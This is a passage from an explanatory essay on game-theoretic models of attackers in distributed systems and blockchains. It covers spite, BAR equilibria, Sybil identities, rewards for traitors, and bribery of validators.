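The attackers in this model send false data but use no electricity. At the simulated equilibrium, the eight vehicles use about 124 units at a price of 0.60 per unit. If an attacker also charged 40 units and the others didn't react, the price would rise to 0.76, even if every vehicle had identified the attacker.

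## Should an attacker be modelled as arbitrary, spiteful or profit-seeking?

Any analysis of an attack must assume something about what the attackers want or can do. To compare the main assumptions, suppose that eleven people work in the workshop and one of them is considering smashing things. She would lose her own payoff of 1 and reduce the payoff of each of the other ten by 5, or 50 in total. Should the others expect her to do it, and what payoff can they rely on?

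### Arbitrary players and unknown motives

If up to t players may be arbitrary, the others have to allow for smashing, and each of them can rely on only 1 − 5t. This guarantee holds whatever the reason for smashing, as long as no more than t players smash.

This safety can lower everyone's payoff. Suppose that each worker could instead stay at home, out of reach of any smasher, for a payoff of 0. Anyone who plans for one arbitrary player will stay at home, because working guarantees only −4. If there is no smasher, all eleven then get 0 when they could each have had 1. Full robustness also requires a strategy that is best whatever the arbitrary players do, and many games have no such strategy.

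Eliaz and Halpern suggest that the same mathematics can also describe deviators who are rational but have preferences that the other players don't know. Both interpretations allow the same behaviour, because for any strategy there are preferences that make it optimal. For example, a player whose payoff is 1 for smashing and 0 for anything else will smash. Eliaz's theorem about what a planner can achieve therefore holds under both interpretations.

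The second reading is more useful when the other players can learn something about the deviator. For example, if she is angry about unpaid wages, the owner can pay them. But if nobody knows anything about her preferences, calling her rational adds nothing.

### Spite at an exchange rate

A spiteful player gains from other people's losses. In a simple version, player i maximises

uᵢ − α × (the sum of everyone else's payoffs),

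where the exchange rate α is how much of her own payoff she would give up to take 1 from somebody else. Smashing costs her 1 and takes 50 from the others, so she will do it if α is above 1/50, or 0.02. If everyone's rate is below 0.02, everybody works and gets 1.

A designer can use this model to work out what would deter a spiteful player. A fine of F raises the threshold to (1 + F)/50, so a fine of more than 24 would deter someone with α = 0.5. Limiting the damage also works. If smashing took only 0.1 from each of the other ten, the same person would gain 0.5 from their losses and give up 1, so she would keep working.

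The difficulty is estimating α. How large it must be to motivate smashing depends on how spite adds up over many victims. If the smasher cares about the total loss, then with 1,001 workers smashing takes 5,000 from the others and the threshold falls to 0.0002, so even a slight grudge would be enough. The threshold is 0.2 in a workshop of any size if the smasher cares about the average loss instead. The payoffs of the original game don't show which version is right.

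Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2020), in *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains*, avoid estimating how spiteful attackers are by assuming extreme spite. Their Byzantine players try to reduce the payoffs of rational players "no matter the cost", much like the malicious nodes of Moscibroda and colleagues. A strategy that limits the harm from such players also limits the harm from milder ones, but it may be a poor response to the milder ones. For example, a worker who stays at home is safe from a determined smasher but wastes her time if the smasher has calmed down.

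### Attackers who want a profit

A profit-seeking worker will not smash, because she would lose 1 and gain nothing. No coalition can profit from smashing either, so the others can rely on getting 1. Profit-seeking attackers are the easiest kind to defend against, because the designer only has to make attacks unprofitable.

However, the attacker's rewards may come from outside the game. A rival business that offers one worker 1.01 to smash things can buy 50 worth of damage. Halaburda, He and Li (2022), in *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers*, describe a model by Auer, Monnet and Shin in which all participants in a shared ledger are rational, but outsiders can bribe them to introduce false messages. Auer and colleagues work out when following the rules pays better than taking the bribe. A designer who relies on such a condition needs a limit on the size of the bribe, just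 as one who plans for arbitrary players needs a limit on their number.

### Three types at once

Real systems usually contain several kinds of participant. In 2005 Lorenzo Alvisi and others introduced the Byzantine–altruistic–rational (BAR) setting to model this mix. Byzantine players may do anything. Altruistic players follow the protocol even when it leaves them worse off, either for the common good or because they cannot change the software. Rational players follow it only if they expect to gain.

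(k,t)-robustness fits this setting, but it is often impossible to achieve. Gorelkina, Laraki and Reynouard (2025), in *BAR Nash equilibrium and application to blockchain design*, propose a weaker concept, the BAR Nash equilibrium or BARNE. Let F be the set of Byzantine players, and let σ be a profile in which the altruistic players follow the protocol. Then σ is a BARNE if each rational player i's strategy in σ is the choice of ρ that maximises

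min over τ of uᵢ(σ[F→τ, i→ρ]).

A rational player expects the Byzantine players to do whatever hurts her most and everyone else to follow σ. BARNE only requires her strategy to maximise her worst-case payoff, whereas fault tolerance would require it to be optimal against every Byzantine strategy profile τ. BARNE also does not account for coalitions of rational players.

Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in a preprint with the same title, show the difference with a company that has two servers. The slow server always gives an employee a payoff of 1. The fast one gives 2, but if too many people connect, it crashes and they all get 0. Suppose there are ten employees and the fast server can take four. If everyone is rational, four people using the fast server and six using the slow one is an equilibrium. But a single Byzantine employee can move from the slow server to the fast one and crash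 it.

If exactly one employee is Byzantine, three rational employees on the fast server and six on the slow one form a BARNE. The three are safe even if the Byzantine employee joins them. None of the six wants to switch, because she would be the fourth rational user and the Byzantine employee could then crash the server. But if he stays on the slow server, one of the six could have got 2 by switching. Her choice is therefore not optimal against everything he might do, and no fully robust equilibrium exists.

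Every game with finitely many players and actions has a BARNE if players may randomise. To prove this, Reynouard and colleagues replace each rational player's payoff with its minimum over all Byzantine behaviour, which leaves an ordinary game among the rational players. A player's average payoff is linear in her own probabilities, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave and continuous, so the usual fixed-point theorem applies. A strategy with the best worst case always exists, whereas the tolerant best response in Vasal and Berry's proof may not exist.

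With BARNE, we gain the existence of an equilibrium but lose protection against harm. Like fault tolerance, BARNE concerns only incentives, so "everyone works" is a BARNE in the workshop however many smashers there are.

The concept also assumes that players know how many Byzantine and rational players there are. If two of the ten employees are Byzantine instead of one, only two rational employees should use the fast server. Gorelkina and colleagues therefore add two stability conditions. A strategy is a locally stable BARNE if it remains a BARNE when the numbers of Byzantine and rational players change slightly. It is globally stable if it remains a BARNE for all numbers up to stated limits, which is closer to the usual meaning of fault tolerance.

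### The verifier's dilemma

Gorelkina and colleagues apply these ideas to blockchains, which are shared records that many computers extend one block at a time. In the protocol they study, a randomly chosen member proposes a block in each round. The other members are supposed to check the block and endorse it if it is valid. If enough members endorse it, the block joins the chain and each endorser earns a reward. Checking a block has a cost, and all members suffer a large loss if an invalid block joins the chain.

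Suppose there are 100 members and a block needs 67 endorsements. The reward is 1, checking costs 0.1, and an accepted invalid block costs every member 100. In the worst case, Byzantine members propose and endorse only invalid blocks.

If ten members are Byzantine and the other 90 check honestly, an invalid block gets ten endorsements. If one rational member stops checking and endorses everything, the block gets eleven, which is still far too few for it to be accepted. She saves 0.1 per block without causing any harm, so honest checking is not a BARNE.

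Her check would matter only if an invalid block had exactly 66 other endorsements. That would take 66 Byzantine members, and the remaining 34 could then never get a valid block accepted. The verifier's dilemma is that engineers try to design systems in which no single participant is critical, but a rational participant will make the effort to check only if her check might be critical.

Free-riding, by contrast, is globally stable if the limits on the numbers of Byzantine and rational members add up to less than 67. In that case, invalid blocks fail even if all the rational members endorse blocks without checking them, so no rational member has any reason to check.

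A larger number of Byzantine members can cause large losses. With ten Byzantine members, 60 rational ones and 30 altruistic ones, an invalid block gets 70 endorsements. One block in ten is then invalid, and a rational member's average payoff is 1 − 10 = −9 per block. She still has no reason to start checking, because an invalid block would get 69 endorsements without hers.

### Fines and trap blocks

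The redesigned protocol adds a fine for anyone who endorses an invalid block. It also sometimes gives a member who is about to propose a block a secret right to propose an invalid one as a trap. She later reveals this right and collects her usual reward, and the members who endorsed the trap pay the fine.

The table shows a rational member's average payoff per block when all other non-Byzantine members check honestly. The fine is 20, and non-Byzantine members set a trap 6 per cent of the time.

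| Protocol | No Byzantine members: she checks | She doesn't check | Ten Byzantine members: she checks | She doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| With fines | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.10 |
| With fines and traps | 0.84 | −0.26 | 0.75 | −2.23 |

Fines alone work only if there are some attackers. If every block is valid, nobody is fined, and checking wastes money again. With fines alone, honest checking is therefore locally stable for most numbers of Byzantine members but not globally stable. Traps ensure there is always something to catch. With both fines and traps, honest checking is a BARNE for any mix of types with at most 33 Byzantine members, and free-riding never is.

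Reynouard and colleagues prove this for any trap probability above (reward + checking cost)/fine, which is 5.5 per cent here. When invalid blocks would fail anyway, a probability above 0.5 per cent is enough. With higher fines, traps can be rarer.

According to Gorelkina and colleagues, honesty is the only globally stable BARNE of the new protocol, but it is not the only BARNE. Suppose there are ten Byzantine, 40 rational and 50 altruistic members, and the rational members do nothing. A valid block then gets 50 endorsements, and one more would make no difference, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Reynouard and colleagues don't want to punish inactivity, because an honest member with a bad connection also appears inactive. They suggest that members could propose empty blocks, which take no work to check, until the system is running again.

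Rational members could also form a group in which one checks each block and tells the others the result. This saves money, but a Byzantine member could trick the others into endorsing an invalid block. If part of each fine goes to whoever reports the offence, a member can profit by misleading her partners and then reporting them, which makes such groups hard to sustain.

Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in a conference abstract with the same title, note that this may fail when the game repeats, because the group can exclude a traitor from all future savings. They also consider whether rational members could police one another without fines, for example by blocking the chain for a while after someone free-rides. But Byzantine members could then trigger the punishment whenever they liked by pretending to be free-riders.

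### Guessing what Byzantine players will do

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues studied a similar committee in 2020. They assume that the Byzantine members propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid blocks, rather than behaving arbitrarily, and they conjecture that this does the most harm. They too find equilibria in which nobody checks or nobody votes. But if accepting an invalid block is costly enough, they also find one in which the committee accepts valid blocks and rejects invalid ones.

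It works by making every check critical. Suppose the committee has 100 numbered members, 20 of them Byzantine, and a block needs 67 votes. The rational members among numbers 1 to 54 check each block, while those among numbers 55 to 100 vote for it without checking. In the worst case, all 20 Byzantine members are in the first group. An invalid block then gets 20 + 46 = 66 votes, one too few. Each checker knows that if she stopped checking, her vote could let the block through, so she has a reason to keep checking. But if the first group contains a 21st Byzantine member, the block gets 67 votes and joins the chain. Reynouard and colleagues object that a system should not depend on knowing the number of attackers so exactly.

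Halaburda and colleagues don't assume any particular Byzantine strategy. In their model, a leader sends a message to the other nodes, the nodes forward it to one another, and each then decides whether to commit to it. A rational node that commits gets a reward R if all the other rational nodes commit too, and a penalty c otherwise. Committing is worthwhile if the probability that they all commit is above c/(R + c), which is 90 per cent for a reward of 1 and a penalty of 9.

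The nodes can't calculate this probability without knowing what the Byzantine nodes will do. Halaburda and colleagues assume the rational nodes are ambiguity averse, meaning they judge each choice by its outcome under the Byzantine strategy that is worst for that choice. A rational node therefore commits only if everything it has received is consistent with a rational leader.

There is always an equilibrium in which the nodes ignore all messages and never commit. Equilibria with agreement also exist if the reward is large enough compared with the penalty. But even a tiny chance that the network is in a bad state, where it loses messages at random, can prevent agreement, because each node has to consider what the others received and what they think it received.

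### Deviation at a price

Worst-case reasoning treats a small departure from the plan and an all-out attack as equally possible. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) propose limiting how large a departure players prepare for. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy against the worst behaviour within a distance ε of what the others are supposed to do. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε is zero, and players prepare for any behaviour when ε is large enough. Such an equilibrium exists for every ε under the same conditions as a Nash equilibrium with randomised strategies.

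One example is a small free-rider problem. Two neighbours each decide whether to contribute to something worth 1 to each of them. Contributing costs 0.4, and one contribution is enough. In the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise, each contributes with probability 0.6 and gets 0.6 on average. If each instead allows for the other's probability being 0.2 lower than planned, both contribute with probability 0.8, and each gets 0.64 on average if nobody deviates. If one of them slips to 0.6, the other still gets 0.6. In the Nash equilibrium, the same slip of 0.2 would have left the other neighbour with 0.52.

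Caution makes both neighbours better off here because it reduces free-riding, much as fear led more people to inoculate on the grid. Too much caution removes this benefit. At ε = 0.4, both always contribute and each is back to 0.6.

In another example, a self-driving car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, which is a disaster if the family crosses after all. For ε between 0.11 and 0.65, in the only robust equilibrium, the car slows down and the family waits. From 0.66 upwards, the car stops and the family still waits, so neither proceeds.

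Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, extend the idea to systems that people or machines steer over time. They replace the fixed distance with a price. Each player i chooses her actions uᵢ to minimise

max over d of [her cost if the others do d − m × ‖d − u₋ᵢ‖²],

where u₋ᵢ is what the others are supposed to do. She imagines an adversary who controls everyone else and wants to raise her cost, but who pays more the further he moves them from their planned behaviour. If m is infinite, he cannot afford to move them at all, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. As m approaches zero, she prepares for the worst case. (The full model includes another penalty that keeps the possible damage finite.)

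In one simulation, a central node and four outer nodes each try to reach a target with little effort. The table shows the central node's cost.

| Central node's strategy | Nobody deviates | Two outer nodes turn hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.45 | 19.70 |
| Strategically robust, m = 0.05 | 4.51 | 9.18 |

The robust strategy leaves the central node 2.06 worse off in normal times and 10.52 better off during an attack, so on average it is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 16 per cent. However, the test is biased towards the robust strategy, because the hostile nodes did exactly what the central node had prepared for.

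*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, an earlier paper by Velasevic and colleagues, includes a test with random errors instead. Two players steer a system together, and one of them makes a constant error of random size. The robust strategy lowers the other player's 95th-percentile cost from 10.80 to 8.12 and her median cost from 1.35 to 1.26, but raises her 5th-percentile cost from 0.04 to 0.32.

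In these models, the player sets m according to how cautious she wants to be and does not have to estimate any attacker's motives. But m could also describe how a spiteful attacker weighs her own losses against harm to her victim. Suppose that a real attacker loses c × ‖d − u₋ᵢ‖² by deviating and values each unit of harm to her victim at α. She then makes the same choices as an imaginary adversary with m = c/α.

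Working is the best choice in the workshop at any level of caution, so strategic robustness doesn't help there, but it does give a different kind of guarantee. If distance means the average number of people who deviate, a worker can rely on an average payoff of 1 − 5ε. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers a 10 per cent chance of one smasher or a 1 per cent chance that all the other ten smash things. It doesn't cover one smasher who is certain to act, which is what a limit of t = 1 is for.

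Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, instead measure the distance in the players' total or average behaviour, such as total demand for electricity. Players then don't have to know what each of the others is doing. Their precautions also cover changes in demand caused by a newcomer who is not on any fixed list of players.

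## What do the bounds say about open systems that anyone can join?

A bound on the harm from t arbitrary players is only as reliable as the assumption that there are at most t of them. In a committee of 100 known people, a designer might reasonably assume that at most ten will misbehave. On an open network, 100 names might belong to 100 people or to 60, and any of those people may be able to register more names later.

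### One attacker, many names

In a Sybil attack, one party takes part in a system under many identities. Douceur, who introduced the idea, showed that a distributed system with no central authority cannot in general prevent this, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues recount in *Identity Amortization* (2026). Suppose a protocol is safe as long as fewer than a third of its members are arbitrary, and it has 100 honest members. Someone who registers 50 more names controls a third of the total, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the attacker pays nothing to break it if registration is free.

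People who only want a larger share of a reward also have a reason to create extra identities. In an example from *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities they report, and each identity costs 0.1. If the others report three in total, a player nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Her best choice is 14, which nets about 6.8. The second identity would be unprofitable only if each identity cost more than 1.5.

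*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about systems in which members earn a private currency by doing things for one another. If identities are free, creating as many as possible is a dominant strategy. But when few others do so, the gain from each extra identity falls quickly, and a modest cost may be enough to deter typical users, though it may not deter somebody who wants to wreck the system.

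Many open systems therefore count something scarcer than names. Bitcoin counts computing power, because participants compete to solve a puzzle for the right to add each block. Proof-of-stake blockchains count coins that participants lock up as a deposit, or stake. Ten names with ten coins each then have the same weight as one name with 100. The limit t now applies to how much of the resource attackers control, which depends on their wealth. Azouvi and Hicks's *SoK* (2019) put the cost of controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power for an hour at about $670,000.

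### Damage per unit of money

If each identity has a price, the bound for large games can be restated in terms of an attacker's budget. Suppose that each identity costs c, and that one player's switch changes anyone else's payoff by at most λ/n. With t attackers among n players, each of the other n − t loses at most tλ/n, so their total loss is at most

(n − t) × tλ/n ≤ λt.

An attacker with a budget of B can buy B/c identities at c each. The total damage is therefore at most λB/c, or λ/c per unit spent. This follows directly from the earlier bound, but it is not a published theorem.

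With λ = 1 and c = 0.05, for example, an attacker who spends 10 can control 200 identities and do at most 200 units of damage. This limit does not depend on the number of players, so a larger population spreads the damage more thinly but need not reduce the total. A high enough c also deters spite, since an attacker who values each unit of harm to others at α cannot make a net gain if c is at least αλ.

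This calculation treats the attackers as existing players who change what they do, but new identities also change the game. Suppose 100 users split a reward of 100 equally, whatever they do. No user's action affects anyone else, so λ is 0 and the formula gives a damage limit of 0. But if an attacker registers 100 more identities, each original user gets 0.5 instead of 1. To cover this attack, λ must include the effect of a newcomer's arrival. Here t newcomers take a total of 100t/(100 + t) from the original users, which is never more than 1 per newcomer, so the corrected limit is 1/c per unit spent.

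The formula is of little use near a threshold. If it takes 34 of 100 voters to break a system, the important quantity is the price of reaching that number, which is 34c if the attacker has to pay for all 34 votes.

### What an identity really costs

The price c is easy to overestimate. A website may require a phone number for each account, but one number can often verify several. Suppose a number costs $10 and works for five accounts, and each account costs another $1 to set up. A hundred accounts with separate numbers would cost $1,100. An attacker who reuses each number five times needs only 20 numbers and pays $300, so the possible damage per dollar is about 3.7 times what the designer expected.

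Maleki and colleagues call this saving identity amortization. In general, if a resource costs K, supports m identities, and each identity has a further cost of a, the designer overestimates the cost of a large attack by a factor of about

(K + a)/(K/m + a),

which is never more than m. Using published prices for phone verification, they find that estimates per account overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3.

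Their other case is Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing traffic through computers called relays. In 2023 Tor raised the number of relays it allows at one internet address from two to eight. In their model, this cut the cost of capturing a quarter of the directories for hidden services by 8 to 72 per cent, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay. If the two cost the same, the saving is 25 per cent.

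Raising the price of the shared resource can hurt honest users more than attackers. If phone numbers cost $20 instead of $10, an honest user with one account pays $10 more, while an attacker who uses each number for five accounts pays only $2 more per account. Allowing only one account per number would raise the attacker's cost to $11 per account without changing what the honest user pays.

Sharing matters less when influence depends on the resource itself, since splitting a stake among more names does not increase its weight. But a participant who behaves gets her stake back, so her only cost is what she could have earned with the money elsewhere. The full stake counts as a cost of attacking only if the system can prove what she did and take the stake before she withdraws it.

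### Rewarding traitors

In many proof-of-stake blockchains, a committee of validators votes on each block. Suppose there are 100 validators with equal stakes and a block needs 67 votes. If network delays split 66 honest validators into two groups of 33 that vote for different blocks, the other 34 can attack by voting for both blocks, giving each one 67 votes. The attackers can then double-spend, which means spending the same coins once in each version of the record.

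The signed votes eventually show who voted twice, and the system can confiscate those validators' deposits. A rational validator may still attack if her share of the stolen money is larger than her deposit. In *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022) add a reward for betraying the other attackers. The reward is larger than the betrayer's share of the stolen money and is paid from the other attackers' confiscated deposits.

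In their protocol, the result of the vote is provisional. Each validator then broadcasts an encrypted message, which normally contains a fingerprint of the provisional result. A traitor instead encrypts proof that members of her coalition voted twice. Once enough messages have arrived, the validators publish the decryption keys. If any message contains valid proof, they settle on one version, pick one traitor at random for the reward, and confiscate the deposits of the other cheats, including traitors who lose the draw. Encryption prevents the remaining attackers from waiting until someone betrays them and then claiming the reward too.

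Suppose that 20 Byzantine and 20 rational validators can steal $10 million, and that the Byzantine ones give up their share. Each rational attacker gets $500,000. Four traitors are enough to stop the theft, because the 36 remaining attackers and half of the 60 honest validators have only 66 votes. If each validator deposits $70,000, the reward is 33 deposits, or $2.31 million. An attacker who expects three others to betray the coalition has a one-in-four chance of the reward and otherwise loses her deposit. Betrayal is worth $525,000 to her on average, more than her $500,000 share of the theft.

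The proof covers a coalition of k rational and t Byzantine players if n is greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t), so the coalition must be smaller than half of the players. The paper's example, with n = 7, k = 1 and t = 2, narrowly fails this condition, since 3k/2 + 3t is 7.5. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that when message delays have no known limit and the coalition includes at least a third of the players, no protocol can be robust unless enough members gain by betraying the coalition.

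A single rational player can be enough to prevent agreement. In *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021), faulty machines stop working but never lie. A group of 101 machines that decides by 51 votes can survive 50 crashes. But if one owner is rational and delays split the other 100 machines in half, she can vote with each half and produce two conflicting decisions. In general, with n machines, k rational players and up to t crashes, no protocol without a reward for betrayal can guarantee agreement when k + 2t is at least n.

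### A larger quorum

The SNARE protocol of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh adapts this idea to a system that requires about 80 per cent of the votes. With 101 validators and a quorum of 81, any two quorums share at least 61 members. A coalition of 60 therefore cannot produce two conflicting final decisions, whatever its members want, so the system needs no deposits to deter it. An existing system with this quorum can get the same protection by adding one more round of voting.

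The drawback is that fewer validators can halt the system. If 21 of the 101 refuse to vote, the rest cannot reach 81, whereas with the usual two-thirds quorum it would take about a third of the validators to halt the system. The guarantee therefore allows at most 20 arbitrary validators. The other 40 members of the coalition may try to create a disagreement, but the guarantee requires that they don't simply stop taking part.

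For coalitions above 60 per cent, SNARE uses deposits and rewards for traitors. The table shows the deposits needed for 101 validators, 20 of them Byzantine, when an attack on a block could steal $10 million per extra version of the record.

| Coalition | Traitors needed | Deposit per validator | Total deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (59%) | None | None | None |
| 65 (64%) | 3 | about $11,500 | $1.2 million |
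| 74 (73%) | 7 | about $48,000 | $4.8 million |

Deposits can be this small because any fork exposes at least 61 cheats, whose deposits pay for a large reward. The limit is 74 because, after the 61 cheats are excluded, the other 40 validators must agree on who gets the reward, and fewer than a third of those 40 may be attackers. Paying every traitor a fixed reward would remove the need for this agreement and raise the limit to about 79 per cent, but would require larger deposits.

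Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh describe the whole result as approximate (k,t)-robustness, with coalitions of up to about 73 per cent and deposits below 0.5 per cent of the gain. Above 60 per cent, however, their argument proves only that betrayal pays slightly better for a member who expects exactly two others to betray the coalition. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the members can still profit if they trust one another. In the coalition of 65, if all 45 rational members stay loyal, each gets about $222,000 and loses at most $11,500. This violates even the weaker form of robustness, which requires that at least one member fail to gain. TRAP has the same gap. These rewards make a conspiracy harder to hold together, but they don't make a united conspiracy unprofitable.

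### Limiting what an attack can earn

TRAP and SNARE also need a limit on how much attackers can steal. TRAP's proof covers a single decision, but a blockchain makes decisions indefinitely, so attackers may be able to profit more than once. *CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2025) proves two impossibility results for quorum-based blockchains.

With the usual two-thirds quorum and no known limit on message delays, a blockchain cannot be secure once Byzantine and rational validators together make up a third of the total. With a known limit on delays, security becomes impossible when they make up two-thirds, because they can then form a quorum without any honest validators. Both results assume that customers accept a payment based on a certificate from the validators, without checking anything else. The one-third result also assumes no limit on validators' available funds or rewards.

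A larger quorum raises the one-third threshold. Under the same assumptions, a quorum is too small if it is no larger than the number of attackers plus half the number of honest validators, rounded down. SNARE has 101 validators and a quorum of 81. With 60 attackers, the sum is 80, one short of the quorum. With 61 attackers, it is 81, so the quorum is too small. Deposits can therefore help against 61 or more attackers only if something limits the gain.

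CoBRA limits the gain by restricting how much the validators confirm at once. Suppose 100 validators each deposit $100,000. Within any period as long as the maximum message delay, they confirm payments worth at most $100,000 in total. In the worst case, 33 Byzantine and 33 rational validators show each of the 34 honest ones a different version of the record. They can then spend the same $100,000 in 34 places, gaining $3.3 million. Even if the 33 rational attackers receive all of it, each gets only $100,000, which equals the deposit she loses. Avarikioti and colleagues assume that she attacks only if she would make a profit.

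This limit would be inconvenient on a busy network, so CoBRA lifts it when more than five-sixths of the validators have signed recent blocks. At that level, more than half of the honest validators must support the same version, and no conflicting version can have that much support. In a sample of one million consecutive blocks from the Cosmos blockchain, over 99 per cent met the five-sixths threshold. The longest run of blocks that didn't meet it lasted about 15 minutes. Payments over 15 minutes averaged about $180,000, well below the smallest validator's stake of about $470,000.

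These figures describe normal conditions. An attacker with just over a sixth of the stake could bring back the limit by refusing to sign. Validators also need to know the value of what they are confirming, which is easy for a payment in the system's own currency but much harder for other digital assets.

If more than a third of the validators are Byzantine, CoBRA can no longer prevent conflicting payments, but it can compensate the victims. The recovery procedure works with up to 55 Byzantine and 11 rational validators out of 100, or just under five-ninths and one-ninth of the total. Attackers can double-spend at most 33 deposits' worth of coins before the honest validators discover the conflict and stop. At least 34 of the attackers can then be identified, so their deposits cover the loss. The validators process the payments from all the conflicting versions of the record and restart from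 a common one. Recovery requires the Byzantine validators to keep taking part most of the time. If they stop voting, nobody loses money to double-spending, but the system halts.

Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, avoid assuming a known maximum delay. Their protocol is designed for just over a third honest validators, and it requires each validator to stake an amount s in proportion to her spendable coins ℓ. To double-spend, the attackers must succeed in two separate attempts to isolate parts of the network, each with probability p. If the Byzantine attackers also use their own gains as bribes, the condition is

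s/ℓ > p².

With p = 0.1, a validator must stake $10 for every $1,000 that she could double-spend. If the attackers can always split the network, so that p = 1, she must stake more than $1,000. Naderi and Gramoli support a small p by pointing to the lack of known successful double-spends on Bitcoin since 2013. That record is weak evidence about a new system, particularly if a small deposit makes an attack more attractive than it was on Bitcoin.

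### When rational members join the attack

All of these proofs start with a fixed number of Byzantine players, but bribes can increase that number. CoBRA's model considers only payments that the blockchain itself can guarantee, and counts a validator who responds to outside incentives as Byzantine. Suppose 33 of 100 validators are Byzantine and 33 are rational. If an outsider bribes ten of the rational ones, there are effectively 43 Byzantine validators, and the system can no longer guarantee that it will prevent double-spends, only that it will recover from them.

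Bribing validators can be much cheaper than buying their stakes. Suppose 100 validators have each staked $1 million and each earn $10 per block. Buying 34 stakes would cost $34 million. But if some kind of misconduct carries no penalty beyond the lost earnings, a briber could persuade 34 purely rational validators to misbehave for one block by paying each slightly more than $10, or about $340 in total. The stake adds to the cost of a bribe only if the validator expects to lose it.

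*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on Ethereum, where validators had staked about $115 billion. It uses the Byzantine–altruistic–rational setting, with the briber in the Byzantine role, and concludes that some kinds of manipulation would cost a tiny fraction of the total stake, partly because the rules don't punish the behaviour the briber would pay for. How well such an attack works depends heavily on the share of altruistic validators, which nobody knows. Real validators might also refuse a bribe because an attack could reduce the value of their own coins, but that reason is weak for a small validator who expects her choice to make no difference to whether the attack succeeds.

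The cost form of the bound can include bribery. If an identity costs c and an existing player will misbehave for b, an attacker will use whichever is cheaper. The damage per unit spent is then at most λ divided by the smaller of b and c.

That covers only the players the attacker pays, and others may follow without being paid. Kalai's computer-buying equilibrium tolerates up to 111 people who always buy computer I. If an attacker pays 112 people to buy it, those who prefer computer M have a reason to switch to it too.

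A coalition can grow without bribes. In *Rational Censorship Attack*, Yeo and Zhang (2025) consider a blockchain whose participants all care only about their rewards. A group with enough voting power to run the system could ignore everyone else and share all the rewards. Someone with 1 per cent of the voting power normally gets 1 per cent of the rewards, but as a member of a group with 80 per cent she would get 1.25 per cent. If she expects such a group to form, she would rather join than be excluded. Yeo and Zhang prove that joining is an equilibrium, even though the risk of exclusion can leave a participant worse off on average than if nobody had started the attack.

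Their result assumes that no participant is too large and that the exclusion stays small enough to go unnoticed, so the currency keeps its value. It also describes only one of the possible equilibria. Yeo and Zhang note that nobody has observed such an attack, perhaps because it is hard to detect or because real participants are not purely rational. Deposits may not help much against a group this large, since it could also refuse to process the penalties.

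### What to check before using a bound

A bound for small groups applies to an open system only if the following conditions hold. The conditions on deposits and message delays are needed only if the proof relies on them.

- The limit t counts whatever gives people influence. If each name has a vote, t must cover all the names that one party could register. If votes depend on stake, it must cover all the stake that one party could buy or borrow.
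- No single cause, such as a software fault or a briber, can affect more than t participants.
- The assumed price of an identity is what an attacker would pay when buying thousands of them, after sharing resources and getting deposits back.
- Membership stays fixed while the bound applies, or the bound includes the harm that newcomers do by joining.
- Each participant's effect on the others is small, and the system normally operates far from any threshold where a few votes could change the outcome.
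- Members who are not already attackers would lose more by joining an attack than anyone would pay them. This requires a limit on both the profits of the attack and the money available from outside.
- The system can prove misconduct before the culprits withdraw their deposits, and enough honest participants remain to enforce the penalty.
- Messages arrive within the time that the proof assumes.
- The guarantee covers the harm that people care about. Protection against double-spending, for example, does not keep a system running when too many validators stop voting.
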